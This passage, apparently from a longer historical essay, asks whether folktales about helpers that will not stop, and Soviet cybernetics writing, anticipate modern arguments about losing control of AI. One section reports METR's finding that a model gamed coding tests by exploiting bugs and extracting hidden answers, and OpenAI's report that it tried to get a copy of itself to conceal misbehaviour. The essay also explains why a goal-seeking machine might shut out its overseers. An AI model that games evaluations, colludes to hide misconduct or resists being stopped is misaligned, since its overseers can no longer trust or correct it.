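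| The helper has a reason to prevent people from stopping it | No, apart from the slaves' revolt in Iceland |
| The helper can make itself more capable | No, although chopping it up can multiply it |

The second row shows how a cautionary tale differs from the value-specification argument. Someone who hears the story of Midas can conclude that he should have worded his wish better, but according to the modern argument, better wording would help and still not be enough.

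The fourth row matters most for the control argument. Lucian's pestle ignores Eucrates because he doesn't know the spell that stops it, and it turns back into wood as soon as Pancrates says the right words. If the pestle could plan, and its goal was to carry as much water as possible, it would have a reason to lock Pancrates out of the house, because his return would end the carrying. This is the reasoning behind instrumental convergence, and nothing in Lucian resembles it. The German mill comes closest when it knocks the captain down, but the tale gives no reason for the blow.

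The tales are also not evidence of how often literal obedience leads to disaster, because storytellers keep the wishes that go wrong. A story in which the apprentice fills one jar and then says the right words to stop would not have lasted eighteen centuries. Even a thousand tales of disaster would therefore not raise the probability that a real machine will cause harm.

Tests of actual machines can provide that kind of evidence. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its attempt to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

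The model often found ways to score well without doing the task as intended. In one case, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests its work had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had run on the same testing software. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

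| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | about 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. The middle one had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR also warned that the wording of the tasks and prompts could affect how often a model cheats. It did not think this model was much more capable than others.

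The result supports Wiener's second step on a small scale. The testers wanted working software but rewarded passing scores, and the model sometimes got a passing score without producing working software. But it was less obedient than Lucian's pestle, because some of its strategies broke its instructions. OpenAI also reported incidents to METR in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. No broom or mill in the tales hides what it is doing. METR found it reassuring that people had caught the behaviour, but said it might worry more about a later model that seemed better behaved, since that model might only have learned to avoid detection. That concern is close to Wiener's fourth step, about machines that nobody can inspect.

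### How folklorists trace a tale

Folklorists face their own form of Galton's problem when similar tales appear in distant countries. They usually start with the Aarne–Thompson–Uther index, which sorts more than 2,000 plots from over 200 societies into numbered types. The magic mill is type 565, and the apprentice who cannot stop the spell is type 325*.

Tales that share a type number have similar plots, but the number doesn't show how they came to be similar. Which tales get the number also depends on who classifies them. The Dutch folktale lexicon *Van Aladdin tot Zwaan kleef aan* notes that an earlier edition of the index listed only two versions of type 325*, both Polish. Ashliman's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (2008) puts Lucian and Goethe under that number, along with tales from Germany, Russia, England, Scotland and Iceland. An anthology by Zipes (2017), also called *The Sorcerer's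 Apprentice*, contains more than fifty stories, but it includes any tale in which a young person obeys or rebels against someone who controls magical powers, so not all of them warn about literal obedience.

Graça da Silva and Tehrani (2016), in *Comparative phylogenetic analyses uncover the ancient roots of Indo-European folktales*, used a method from evolutionary biology to study how folktales spread. They recorded which of 275 magic tales appeared among 50 peoples who speak Indo-European languages, a family that stretches from Ireland to India. Using a family tree of the languages, they found 100 tales that closely related peoples shared more often than chance would explain. Related peoples often live near each other, however, and could have borrowed tales from their neighbours, so the researchers compared the effect of belonging to the same branch of the language family with the effect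 of living within 1,000 kilometres. Inheritance from a common ancestor explained the pattern better for 76 of the 100 tales.

One analysis traced the tale "The Smith and the Devil" to the ancestral Indo-European population with a probability of 87 per cent. A smith sells his soul for the power to join any materials together, then uses it to stick the devil to something immovable, such as a tree. If the estimate is right, people have been telling this story since the Bronze Age. The smith outwits a more powerful being, which is nearly the opposite of what the control argument predicts. The analysis tentatively placed three other tales that far back, but the tales of the mill and the apprentice were not among them.

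This method separates inheritance from borrowing, and both count as diffusion. It cannot identify independent invention, because a tale that several peoples invented separately could have much the same geographic spread as one carried by sailors or printed books. The lack of a family-tree pattern doesn't prove separate invention either. *How oral traditions develop* (Urban, 2025) examines 41 versions of a story about a half-bear, half-human boy, told in the Quechuan languages of the Andes. The story came from Europe, and a Spanish chronicler recorded it in Ecuador before 1586. Yet none of geography, language or a family tree explained the differences between versions well. Urban suggests that Andean storytellers freely recombine material from different stories to comment on their own circumstances.

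Odd details are more useful for tracing these tales. Two peoples are unlikely to have separately invented a magic mill that makes the sea salty by grinding on the sea floor. The folklorist Keigo Seki counted fourteen versions of the mill tale in Japan, one in China and none in India, and his colleague Kunio Yanagita included it in a group of tales that may have come to Japan from abroad. *Why the Ocean is Salty*, in the USC Digital Folklore Archives, records a version told by a Vietnamese-born doctor in Los Angeles. Like the Norwegian tale, it has a rich brother, a poor brother and a helpful old man. The tale therefore probably didn't arise independently in Japan or Vietnam.

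A Philippine story in Ashliman's collection explains why the sea is salty without a mill or a wish, which shows how different an independent answer to that question can look. A giant builds a goddess a palace of salt bricks, and the ocean, tired of the workmen crossing it, sends waves that wash the bricks away.

Another odd detail, the chopped-up helper that multiplies, appears in both Lucian's tale and the German mill story, even though the index lists them under different types. A German storyteller may well have borrowed it from the apprentice tale, perhaps through Goethe. The Midas story shares no such detail with the mill or pestle stories. People may have independently invented the basic idea of a backfiring wish many times, since it takes only a careless wish and a surprise.

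A resemblance to the tales is therefore weak evidence that a later writer had read Wiener. A Polish or Soviet author who compared a computer to Goethe's broom could have taken the comparison directly from Goethe. The points Wiener added, such as his warning about machines that nobody can inspect until they have finished, are better evidence of whether an author knew his work.

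## Mechanical guards and servants in ancient Chinese and Indian legend

Lucian's pestle carries water by magic, but storytellers in ancient China and India described artificial people that craftsmen built from wood, leather and pins. These seem closer to modern machines. If the storytellers worried about losing control of such figures, that worry would be many centuries older than any expressed in English.

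### Yan Shi's performer

The best-known Chinese example appears in the *Liezi*, a Daoist book traditionally attributed to the sage Lie Yukou. Graham (1960) translates the story in full in *The Book of Lieh-tzu*. King Mu of Zhou is returning from a tour of the west when he meets a craftsman named Yan Shi. The next day Yan Shi arrives with a companion. When the king asks who the man is, Yan Shi answers that he made it and that it can do tricks. It strides about, looking up and down. It sings in tune when Yan Shi pushes its cheek and dances in time when he clasps its hand. Despite what Yan Shi told him, the king comes to believe he is watching a real man.

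Near the end of the show, the performer winks and beckons to the king's concubines. The king is furious and wants to execute Yan Shi on the spot. Terrified, Yan Shi cuts the performer open and takes it apart, revealing leather, wood, glue and lacquer, and a full set of artificial organs. The king removes the organs one at a time and finds that the performer can't speak without its heart, see without its liver or walk without its kidneys. Satisfied, he wonders aloud whether human skill can achieve as much as the Creator, and takes the performer home in one of his carriages.

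The king is angry at Yan Shi, the maker, because he thinks a strange man has flirted with his women in front of him. His anger ends when he learns that the man is only a machine. He would hardly have taken the machine home if it had frightened him. Nobody in the story explains the wink, and nothing in the text suggests whether Yan Shi planned it as a final trick or the machine did something he never intended.

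In a fourth-century note on this story, Zhang Zhan, a commentator on the *Liezi*, complained that some people had recently begun to claim that "man's intelligence is produced through a mechanism". He allowed that perfect craftsmanship would come close to nature's own, but he denied that the story showed things working without a spirit to control them. The view he opposed is close to the first step of the superintelligence argument, because if minds are mechanisms, a craftsman could in principle build one. But the performer only matches a human being, and neither the story nor Zhang's comment raises the possibility that it could build something better than itself.

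In the next story in the *Liezi*, an archer called Ji Chang learns everything his teacher can show him, decides that his teacher is the only man alive who can still match him, and sets out to kill him. They shoot at each other until their arrows run out, then weep and swear to live as father and son. So whoever arranged the book knew the idea of a dangerous successor, but the successor in this story is human.

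### Did the story come from India?

A Buddhist story has almost the same plot. It survives in Chinese in the *Sheng jing*, a collection that the monk Dharmaraksa translated in 285. Zhou Daxing (2016), in *《列子》與佛經* (*Liezi and Buddhist Texts*), quotes both versions and reviews a long dispute about them. In the Buddhist version, a prince who is a gifted craftsman travels to a foreign kingdom whose king loves skilled crafts. He makes a wooden man and passes it off as his son. It sings and dances, then winks at the queen, and the king orders his men to cut off its head. The prince weeps and begs for his son's life. When the king refuses, the prince asks to do the killing himself. He pulls a pin out of the wooden man's shoulder, and it falls to pieces. The king, amazed that he has been angry with a piece of timber, gives him a fortune in gold.

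Ji Xianlin, a Chinese scholar of ancient India, concluded in an essay drafted in 1948 that the *Liezi* had taken its story from the Buddhist one.

1. The stories agree even in small details such as the wink, so nobody could believe that they arose separately.
2. The Buddhist episode belongs to a longer tale about five princes, and that tale has relatives in India and Central Asia. The episode therefore came from India too.
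3. The only Chinese translation of it dates from 285, so someone compiled the *Liezi* after that.
4. Zhang Zhan probably forged the whole book, including its preface.

Zhou rejects the last step as absurd, and he is right that one borrowed story cannot show that a whole book is a forgery. The second step is also open to doubt, because Ji found related versions of the tale of the princes, but nobody had found another source for the episode with the wooden man, which a translator could have added.

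Other scholars have accepted the resemblance and explained it differently. Xu Kangsheng thinks that someone inserted the Buddhist story into an older *Liezi*. Luo Man suggests that the story reached China centuries before Dharmaraksa. Ma Da argues that it arose independently in China, where an author could have drawn on real skilled craftsmen and touchy rulers. In the third century the Chinese craftsman Ma Jun did make wooden figures that beat drums, played pipes and juggled balls and swords. Xiao Dengfu believes that the borrowing went the other way and that Buddhist translators embellished their scriptures with Chinese material.

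Zhou supports that last possibility with a detail from the Buddhist version, in which the king praises the wooden man for having 360 joints. Several early Chinese books give the human body 360 joints, to match the days of the year, and Zhou knows of no such idea in Indian Buddhism. This is good evidence that Chinese ideas influenced the translation, but weak evidence about where the plot came from, since a translator working in China could have put a familiar number into a foreign story.

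A tenth-century encyclopedia quotes another version, in which Yan Shi ties straw into the shape of a man, dresses it in coloured cloth and makes it dance. The straw man beckons to the king's women with its hand, which angers the king. The performer in the *Liezi* both beckons and winks, whereas the straw man only beckons and the Buddhist figure only winks. The *Liezi* version could therefore combine a Chinese story with an Indian one, though the straw man story may equally be a shortened retelling of the *Liezi*.

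Graham found a clue to the date of the *Liezi* at the end of the same chapter, where a prince refuses to believe in fireproof cloth. Graham thinks the author meant to remind readers of Cao Pi, an emperor of the 220s who doubted reports of such cloth and had to admit his mistake when some arrived. That would place at least this passage in the third century or later, when Buddhist stories were already reaching China. In *六朝小説と仏典の関係に関する一考察*, a study of Chinese tales and Buddhist scriptures, Wang Xudong treats it as accepted scholarship that Chinese authors of the following period reworked Buddhist stories, and another of his examples also comes from the *Liezi*.

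Nomura Gakuyo made the same claim about Yan Shi in a Japanese book of 1923, twenty-five years before Ji's draft, so the claim itself may be a multiple discovery. The Japanese scholar Kobayashi Katsuhito judged this a coincidence, and Zhou agrees, since nobody can show that Ji had read Nomura. Zhou then uses the case to defend the idea that distant storytellers could also have agreed by chance. The comparison doesn't work because Nomura and Ji noticed the same resemblance in the same two texts, while storytellers with no common source would have had to invent the lifelike performer, the flirtation, the jealous king, the threatened execution and the dismantling, all in the same order. Some contact is therefore far more likely than none. India is the more likely starting point, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

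### The guards of the Buddha's relics

The Indian legend builds on a real religious tradition about the Buddha's remains. *Asoka and the Buddha-Relics* (Rhys Davids, 1901) reports that in the oldest account, the Buddha's followers divided them into eight shares and gave one to Ajatasattu, king of Magadha in north-eastern India. In later stories, Ajatasattu hides relics underground, protected by mechanical guards. *Two terms* (Karashima, 2016) quotes a translation of a Pali chronicle in which a god builds the guards. He sets up figures of ferocious animals and, inside the relic chamber, wooden figures whose swords whirl as fast as the wind.

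The most elaborate version is in the *Lokapannatti*, a Pali cosmology from Burma that *Weird Revisited Robots of Rome* (2018), a gaming blog post, dates to the eleventh or twelfth century. The historian Adrienne Mayor retells the legend in The Conversation's *Robots guarded Buddha's relics in a legend of ancient India*. In it, machine-makers live in Roma-visaya, the kingdom of Rome, among people Indians called Yavanas, or Greeks. Their machines trade, farm, and catch and execute criminals. No maker may leave the country or reveal the craft, and machines hunt down and kill anyone who tries.

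A young craftsman from Ajatasattu's capital wants to learn the secret and is reborn in Rome. He marries the master's daughter, learns the trade and steals the plans. He expects to die on the way home, so he cuts open his thigh, hides the plans inside, sews up the wound and tells his son to take his body to India. The machines kill him, and his son recovers the plans from the body and builds the guards for Ajatasattu.

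A prophecy holds that the guards will stay at their posts until a future king distributes the relics across the land. About two centuries later, King Ashoka finds the chamber and has to fight them. In one version, a god shoots arrows into the bolts that hold the guards together. In another, the craftsman's son, still alive, explains how to disable them, and Ashoka takes command of the mechanical army.

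### A craft from Rome

In this legend, Indians learn to make automata by stealing a foreign secret. Foreign builders appear in other stories too. The Indologist Karttunen (2000), in *Science Fiction Question for an Indologist*, notes that Buddhist and Jain stories include machines that do housework, usually built by Yavanas, who also make flying machines.

Such stories suggest that Indian storytellers had heard of Greek automata, but they don't prove that anyone carried real plans to India, since storytellers often place marvels in distant countries. Mayor thinks the legend may preserve a memory of very early contact. Greek ambassadors lived in the Indian capital around 300 BC, and Ashoka corresponded with Ptolemy II of Egypt, who had paraded animated statues through Alexandria in 279 BC. She admits that she cannot date the legend and that most scholars assume a medieval origin.

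The name of the country fits a later date better, because Rome did not rule the Greek-speaking east in Ashoka's time. A storyteller who called the Greeks' home the kingdom of Rome was probably working long afterwards. A column in ThePrint, an Indian news site, proposes that medieval embassies between the Deccan in southern India and the caliphs of Baghdad brought back knowledge of automata. It presents this as highly likely, though not documented. It also notes that the eleventh-century king Bhoja wrote a treatise describing artificial animals and fountains, so Indian readers were interested in the subject at about the time of the *Lokapannatti*.

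Some of the Indian material may have originated locally. According to *Automata in the Indian Cultural Imagination*, the scholar Signe Cohen contrasts the wooden figures in Indian tales with the metal ones in Greek tales and links the wooden figures to puppet theatre. Puppetry could have inspired stories about lifelike figures without Greek influence.

Stories also spread from India. Begus (2020) traces one, about a painter and a mechanical maiden, as it travelled with Buddhism to Tibetans, Chinese and Tocharians, a people of Central Asia. In a Chinese version that Zhou cites, a carpenter fools a painter with a wooden woman who serves him food and drink. The painter takes revenge by painting a picture of himself hanged, which makes the carpenter think he is dead. Counting the Chinese, Tibetan and Tocharian versions as three independent ideas about artificial people would repeat Tylor's mistake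 with marriage customs.

### The worries in the tales

These tales arose without influence from English-language writers, so they could have given later Asian authors their own source of worries about machines. But none of the three core arguments appears in them. In the stories about Yan Shi, the wooden son and the mechanical maiden, people mistake a machine for a person. In the first two, the danger comes from an insulted king, and the maker can end the performance by pulling out a pin or opening the machine's chest.

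The relic guards come closer. They attack Ashoka, the king for whom they are supposed to keep the relics, because they can't tell him from a thief. A reader could see a badly stated goal in this, since the guards stop everyone when the builder wanted to stop only the wrong people. Yet the legend treats their long watch as a success. They keep the relics safe until the right king comes, as the prophecy requires, and no one regrets having built them. They also don't prevent Ashoka from learning how to disable them, though, as with Lucian's pestle, it is difficult to find someone who knows how.

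The Roman machines are frightening, which counts against the claim that Asian traditions contain no fear of machines. But they enforce a human law, and the craftsman's enemies are the people who want to keep a monopoly. The story may remind modern readers of industrial espionage or arms control. It is a poor match for loss of control, because the machines never turn on the rulers they serve.

The nearest Chinese case is a runaway carriage. *Ancient Chinese Automata* (2014), a blog post, lists a wooden chariot, first described in the first century AD, that had wooden horses and a wooden driver and ran away with its inventor's mother. The inventor does lose control of the machine, but the machine needs no intelligence for this to happen, since the same could happen with a cart that had a faulty brake.

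Indian authors were often more interested in what the figures could teach about people. In a lecture reported by Ohio University (2018), Cohen described robots in ancient Indian texts as "fragments and brief interludes" in works about other things. Her later book, *I, Yantra*, links them to the question of what makes something a sentient being. Zhou quotes a Buddhist scripture that reached Chinese readers in the second century. It compares perfect wisdom to a wooden figure that moves and delights a crowd without thinking that it ought to. The comparison depends on the figure having no aims of its own, whereas the machine in the modern control argument resists interference because it has a goal to protect.

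### Modern retellings

Modern writers often make the tales sound more like science fiction. *A History of Robotics* (2014) presents Yan Shi's machine as an invention from between 1023 and 957 BC. Those are the dates of the story's setting, and the text was probably written more than a thousand years later. The post also calls the machine "the robot" when it winks, where Graham writes "the performer". An older English translation, published online under the name of Lie Yukou, has an "automaton" that makes "sundry advances" to the ladies, which suggests a bolder machine than one that winks and beckons. The blog that lists the runaway chariot suggests, as a joke, that it may be the first Cylon, one of the robots that try to exterminate humanity in the television series *Battlestar Galactica*.

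Mayor overstates her evidence when she calls the relic legend proof that ideas about building automata were widespread in antiquity. The text may date from the eleventh century, so it cannot prove that by itself. Greek sources are better evidence for her claim.

Lourdusamy (2024) gives the boldest reading of the legend in the conference paper *Technology and Human Liberation*, where he finds a "mysterious warning" about technological civilisation. He places atomic, hydrogen and neutron bombs in the kingdom of Rome, and concludes that the machines will inevitably kill the people who deal with them. This contradicts his own summary of the plot, in which the son builds the guards and survives. Lourdusamy acknowledges that he cannot read Pali and that he wants to make the legend relevant to the present. He also cites a 1984 article by Raimon Panikkar whose title already linked the legend to the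 destiny of technological civilisation. An author who now quotes the *Lokapannatti* as an ancient Buddhist warning about AI may therefore be repeating a worry from the nuclear age.

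## The spread of cybernetics by translation, and Soviet writing on machine control

After the Second World War, people who worried about machines could draw on cybernetics, a much newer source than legend. Norbert Wiener published *Cybernetics* in 1948, and by 1961 Soviet and Polish readers could buy translations of books by him and by the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. Cybernetics could therefore be a common source for Russian and American versions of the control argument.

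### Feedback and goals

The central idea of cybernetics was feedback. A device measures the result of its action, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference, as a thermostat does when it turns on the heating in a cold room. Majewski (2018) relates in *Between an Animal and a Machine* that Wiener and his wartime colleagues found the same mathematics in calculating machines and nervous systems. Wiener also described machines that learn from experience to reach a goal more effectively. In 1948 Ashby built the Homeostat, which changed its own behaviour to keep certain quantities within limits, much as a body stays stable in a changing environment.

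These ideas make questions about control hard to avoid. If someone opens a window to cool a room while the thermostat is set to 20 degrees, the heating comes on and works against him, because the thermostat corrects any departure from its target, including a deliberate one. He can easily turn down the dial. But a learning machine may find methods that nobody foresaw. If people don't realise that its target is wrong, or can't change it, the machine may undo their corrections as it would undo the effect of a draught, without needing any wish to rebel.

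### When people could read the books

At first, politics kept these books out of the Soviet Union and its allies. Majewski quotes the 1955 Polish edition of a philosophical dictionary, edited by M. Rozental and P. Yudin, which defines cybernetics as "a reactionary pseudoscience" opposed to the teaching of Ivan Pavlov, the Russian physiologist who studied conditioned reflexes. After 1956 official opinion reversed within a few years. Flores (2022), in *Soviet Cybernetics*, introduces the paper by S. L. Sobolev, A. I. Kitov and A. A. Lyapunov that first treated the subject favourably in the Soviet scientific press. By 1959 cybernetics had an entry in a Soviet medical encyclopedia, where Shreyder (1959), in *Cybernetics*, defined it as the science of the general laws of control.

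The table gives the dates of the main books.

| Year | Book |
|---|---|
| 1948 | Wiener's *Cybernetics*, in English |
| 1950 | Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a book on cybernetics and society, in English |
| 1958 | *The Human Use of Human Beings* in Russian |
| 1959 | Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* in Russian, with an introduction by the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov |
| 1960 | *The Human Use of Human Beings* in Polish |
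| 1961 | Ashby's *Introduction* in Polish; *The Human Use of Human Beings* in Georgian |
| 1971 | *Cybernetics* in Polish |

*God and Golem, Inc.* also appeared in Russian, under a title meaning "The Creator and the Robot". Wiener completed the book no earlier than 1963, so neither the original nor the translation can have influenced the Soviet texts of 1958 to 1961.

Some people read the books before they were translated. In Kraków, Mieczysław Choynowski, whose suggestion about machines Good later acknowledged, set up a science seminar and wrote to institutions in Canada and the United States to ask for books. Stanisław Lem, also in Kraków, read *Cybernetics* in English with a dictionary, many years before the Polish edition.

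Opponents of cybernetics also spread knowledge of it, since they had to explain at least some of what they were attacking. In 1954 Stanisław Bogusławski, Henryk Greniewski and Jerzy Szapiro published six dialogues in a Polish philosophical quarterly in which a Marxist critic argues with a supporter of cybernetics. By the end the supporter calls himself an ex-follower. In 1959 Greniewski published an introduction to cybernetics for readers without a mathematical background, so Poles could then learn the subject without reading Wiener. A writer could therefore have known a book's contents before a translation made it widely available.

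Editors could also influence how readers interpreted a translated book. An introductory note in the 1961 Georgian edition of Wiener, *Kibernetika da Sazogadoeba*, describes him as optimistic about what cybernetics could do for a peaceful world. It criticizes him for not seeing capitalism as the main obstacle to scientific progress, and recommends the book as a guide to the state of cybernetics in capitalist countries. A reader who accepted this could take Wiener's worries seriously but conclude that they applied only to machines there.

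### Dubarle's governing machine

Ideas also travelled towards Wiener. In 1947 Enrique Freymann, who ran the Paris publishing house Hermann, suggested that Wiener write the book that became *Cybernetics*, and Hermann published it. According to Triclot's *La machine à gouverner* (2010), *Le Monde* ran an article by the Dominican Dominique Dubarle about the book on 28 December 1948, a few weeks after it came out. Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique* describes him as a philosopher trained in mathematical logic. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints the whole article.

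The speed of computing machines impressed Dubarle and later worried Wiener. A machine could calculate a shell's path in thirty seconds, before the shell reached its target, while a skilled person needed at least two days. Dubarle expected machines to run a postal bank and beat average chess players, and then asked whether a machine might govern. He reasoned roughly as follows.

1. Politics and economic life resemble games as the mathematician John von Neumann had analysed them, although they have many players and incomplete rules.
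2. A machine that collected enough information could estimate what people would probably do and choose the best response.
3. A state that owned such a machine would be the best-informed player in every part of the game and the only one coordinating all the decisions.
4. It could leave every other player to choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with its plan. It would need no violence to do so.

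Dubarle did not expect this soon, because people change the rules while they play. His example was the recent American election, in which the Gallup poll had failed to predict Harry Truman's victory. As far as he could judge, people would become predictable enough only if most of them remained unaware of what was happening while better-informed players exploited them, or if they willingly handed the game over to a few leaders. He noted that the informed players could deliberately keep everyone else unaware. A government with a prediction machine would thus have a reason to make its citizens easier to predict, whatever policies it pursued.

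This is a strong argument about power, but it differs from the control argument because the state still controls the machine, even though citizens have lost control of the state. Dubarle did mention that faults in a program could cause something like madness, with the machine carrying on absurd work, but he assumed that somebody would eventually fix it. He did not ask what would happen if the state had given its machine the wrong goal.

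His text is clearly derived from Wiener's book, since he was reviewing it and borrowed its comparison between computers and nervous systems. The governing machine seems to be his own addition, and Wiener took it seriously enough to respond. *La pluralité des rapports à la technique et la science politique plurielle* describes the exchange as a debate between the two men. An early worry about machine rule therefore passed from a French philosopher to an American mathematician, eleven years before Wiener gave his Chicago lecture on machines with the wrong purpose.

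Soviet engineers wanted to build something close to what Dubarle feared. Flores describes Kitov's idea of a "big computer" as a forerunner of the work of Viktor Glushkov, who designed OGAS, a computer network intended to help manage the planned economy. Planners could use such a system to get better information about production. These plans show that governing with machines appealed to people in Moscow and Kyiv, but they are poor evidence that anyone there worried about losing control of the machines.

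### Dneprov's learning machine

Soviet fiction comes closer to the core arguments. Anatoly Dneprov, a physicist at an institute of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, wrote a story about a "self-improving electronic machine" called Siema (also written Suema), after the English initials. The story appears in English in Yefremov, Dnieprov and colleagues' *More Soviet Science Fiction*.

On a night train, an engineer tells a fellow passenger how he built Siema. He had been designing translation machines when an old war injury damaged his memory. In hospital he read Pavlov's lectures and came to believe that nerves carry signals in the same code of zeros and ones that computers use. He thought the important difference was that a brain improves itself through experience, while a machine's memory grows only when somebody adds to it. He set out to build a machine that would need little or no help to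 add to its memory.

Siema has a metal column for a body and a glass sphere for a head, which stores about thirty billion signals. When it reads a book, it keeps only the new words, facts and patterns of reasoning. Each new pattern lets it answer more kinds of question, and tens of thousands of spare circuits switch on automatically as it develops. It soon tells its maker not to talk nonsense. According to the publisher's summary, it eventually goes after him with a scalpel, "the better to study his higher nervous system".

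The engineer who made Siema built it to acquire knowledge, and it attacks him to learn about him, not out of resentment. This is close to the value-specification argument. The story contains less of the superintelligence argument, since Siema improves by reading and using spare parts that the engineer supplied, not by designing a better machine.

The ending also lacks the pessimism of the modern argument. In his introduction to the anthology, the American writer Isaac Asimov compares the plot to *Frankenstein* and observes that Dneprov left out the usual moral about things people should not meddle with. The designer only has to improve the design, and the narrator looks forward to a new Siema, assuming that the next attempt can get it right.

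The machine in Dneprov's story comes from cybernetics, where the engineer says he found the results of many sciences brought together. It is unclear whether Dneprov also took the danger from Wiener. The story mentions translation machines of 1955, and the English anthology has a 1962 library catalogue number, so he wrote it between those dates. That could be before or after Wiener's 1960 essay, and *The Human Use of Human Beings* was available in Russian for the second half of that period.

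Pavlov gave Dneprov a Russian reason to treat the mind as a mechanism, which is close to the first step of the superintelligence argument. In Dneprov's story, the engineer builds his machine by combining Pavlov's ideas with cybernetics, which the philosophical dictionary had condemned only a few years earlier as an attack on Pavlov.

### Darwin on the island

Dneprov's other well-known story on the subject, "Crabs on the Island", takes Charles Darwin's ideas as its starting point. Sokol (2023) dates the Russian text to 1958, while Schlock Value's *Crabs Take Over the Island* (2021) cites a Russian collection from 1959. Both dates are too early for Wiener's 1960 essay to have influenced the story.

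*Read “Crabs on the Island,” sixties Soviet sci-fi by Anatoly Dneprov* (2019) reproduces the story's opening. An engineer named Cookling lands on a tropical island less than two miles across with the narrator, Bud, whom he first met at a military firing range. They unload ten crates and spend three days spreading blocks of iron, copper and zinc over the island. The last crate holds a metal crab that weighs about ten pounds and has a small mirror on its back that turns towards the sun. When Bud asks why they are there, Cookling says they have come to test Darwin's theory.

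By the next morning there are two crabs. Larque Press (2018) describes what follows as an experiment with self-replicating, evolving robots of possibly unlimited military value, in which the engineer learns he was badly equipped to play Mother Nature.

Wiener's factory owner loses control by giving a machine the wrong instruction, whereas Cookling loses it through natural selection, which favours whatever survives and copies itself. He will get a useful weapon only if the crabs best at surviving on his island also serve his purpose, and nothing in the process ensures that they will. Giving the first crab more detailed instructions would not be enough, because its descendants can differ from it.

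The common-source explanation works well here. Butler also applied Darwin's ideas to machines, and Dneprov names Darwin on the first pages. Their agreement that machines might evolve beyond human control comes partly from Darwin, so it shouldn't count as two fully separate discoveries.

Von Neumann may have been a second source for Dneprov. Readers of *Cybernetics* could easily have come across his name, and *From Idea to Reality* describes how, by the late 1940s, he saw self-reproduction and evolution as ways to produce machines complex enough to solve practical problems. Cookling uses them for much the same reason. As a physicist at an Academy institute, Dneprov could have heard of this work, but anyone who applied Darwinian evolution to factory production might have had the same idea. We therefore cannot determine whether he drew on von Neumann.

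### Kolmogorov on purposes that change

On 6 April 1961 Kolmogorov, the mathematician who had introduced Ashby to Russian readers, lectured at Moscow State University on "Automata and Life". The lecture drew great interest and strong criticism. *Cybernetics Expected and Cybernetics Unexpected* (Berg, Kol’man and Pekelis, 1968) includes an English translation of it and a reply by Kol’man, a member of the Czechoslovak Academy of Sciences.

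Much of the lecture concerns whether machines can live and think. But Kolmogorov also raised two questions that bear on control, asking whether machines could reproduce themselves and evolve into much better ones, and whether they could set themselves problems that their builders had never given them. Some people avoided these questions by defining a machine as a mere human artefact. He thought this an unintelligent way to deal with interesting problems, and he argued for a wider view of purpose.

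1. Many people assumed that cybernetics dealt only with systems whose purpose someone had set in advance.
2. Living things also act purposefully, for example by protecting themselves and reproducing, yet nobody assigned them these purposes. They developed through evolution.
3. Purposes continue to change as evolution goes on, so anyone who imitates life with automata has to take such changes into account.

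Wiener advised checking a machine's purpose at the start. If Kolmogorov was right, that might not be enough for a machine that reproduces and evolves, because its purpose could change later. Dneprov's crabs illustrate the same problem.

Kolmogorov did not turn it into a warning. He mentioned a machine that wants to control humanity only as the subject of a witty story by Lem, while discussing how unlike people an artificial being might be. He suggested that an intelligent creature might look like mould spread over rocks. At the end he called the fear of automata that simulate people "silly and senseless". He meant people's discomfort at the thought that science could fully describe a person, or even encode one and send him by telegraph, so he was not rejecting the control argument.

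Kolmogorov's lecture derives from cybernetics but also adds to it. By 1961 he certainly knew Ashby's book, and he referred to Turing's work on whether a machine can think. The only threatening machine in the lecture came from Poland. Kolmogorov's point about changing purposes could easily have come from evolutionary biology.

### A recorded objection

Kol’man rejected the idea that machines could have purposes of their own. He quoted Kolmogorov's earlier article for the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia*, which said that even the most complex machines perform auxiliary operations for purposes people establish, and maintained that this was still true. He argued that a machine that writes its own program or improves itself does so because its designer gave it that ability. However much freedom people allow machines, man "will always stand near the cradle". In their foreword, he and his fellow editors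 extended the claim to machines that build more modern versions of themselves, a case they called almost fantastic.

The argument explains where a machine's abilities come from, but people may still be unable to predict what the machine does with them, as Wiener's checkers program showed, or to stop it. Kol’man would have needed to show that a designer who lets a machine change its methods can still correct the results.

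Still, Kol’man’s reply is the kind of recorded rejection that histories of AI risk usually lack. But he relied heavily on the Marxist principle that living things differ from non-living ones in quality, not just in complexity. Although he accepted that Marxists should revise their positions when science required it, he thought cybernetics had only confirmed this one. Someone who starts from that principle will probably deny that machines have purposes of their own, whether or not the control argument is sound. In Goldman’s terms, such a rejection is a poor way to discriminate between a sound argument and an unsound one, so it should lower a reader’s confidence in the control argument only a little.

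### How far a common source explains the Soviet texts

Cybernetics explains why Soviet writers, like Wiener, thought of machines as pursuing goals and learning from experience, and compared them with nervous systems. It explains much less well who came to worry about such machines. Kolmogorov discussed self-improving machines with changing purposes and encouraged people to enjoy the prospect, while Dneprov wrote about similar machines and imagined one picking up a scalpel. If reading cybernetics were enough to produce the control argument, Kolmogorov should have been among the first in Moscow to make it.

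The Soviet texts do more than copy Wiener's warnings, but they don't independently confirm them. The best candidate for a separate contribution is the idea that a machine's purposes may drift as it evolves, which Dneprov dramatised and Kolmogorov put into general terms. Even that idea probably goes back to Darwin. The two men therefore count as fewer than two independent supporters of the control argument, and it is doubtful that Kolmogorov supported it at all, since he never endorsed its conclusion.

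Censorship and editorial caution make the Soviet record harder to interpret. Asimov thought that Soviet authors would have trouble publishing warnings about where their own society was heading, and he suspected that the stories available in English had been carefully selected. Dneprov's two plots fit that concern. Siema's inventor, a Soviet veteran, gets the chance to build a better machine, while Cookling, who has a foreign name and works for an Admiralty, is killed by his own invention. Two stories are too few to establish a rule, but a Soviet writer who was afraid of Soviet machines would have had good reason to set the disaster abroad or leave the story unpublished.

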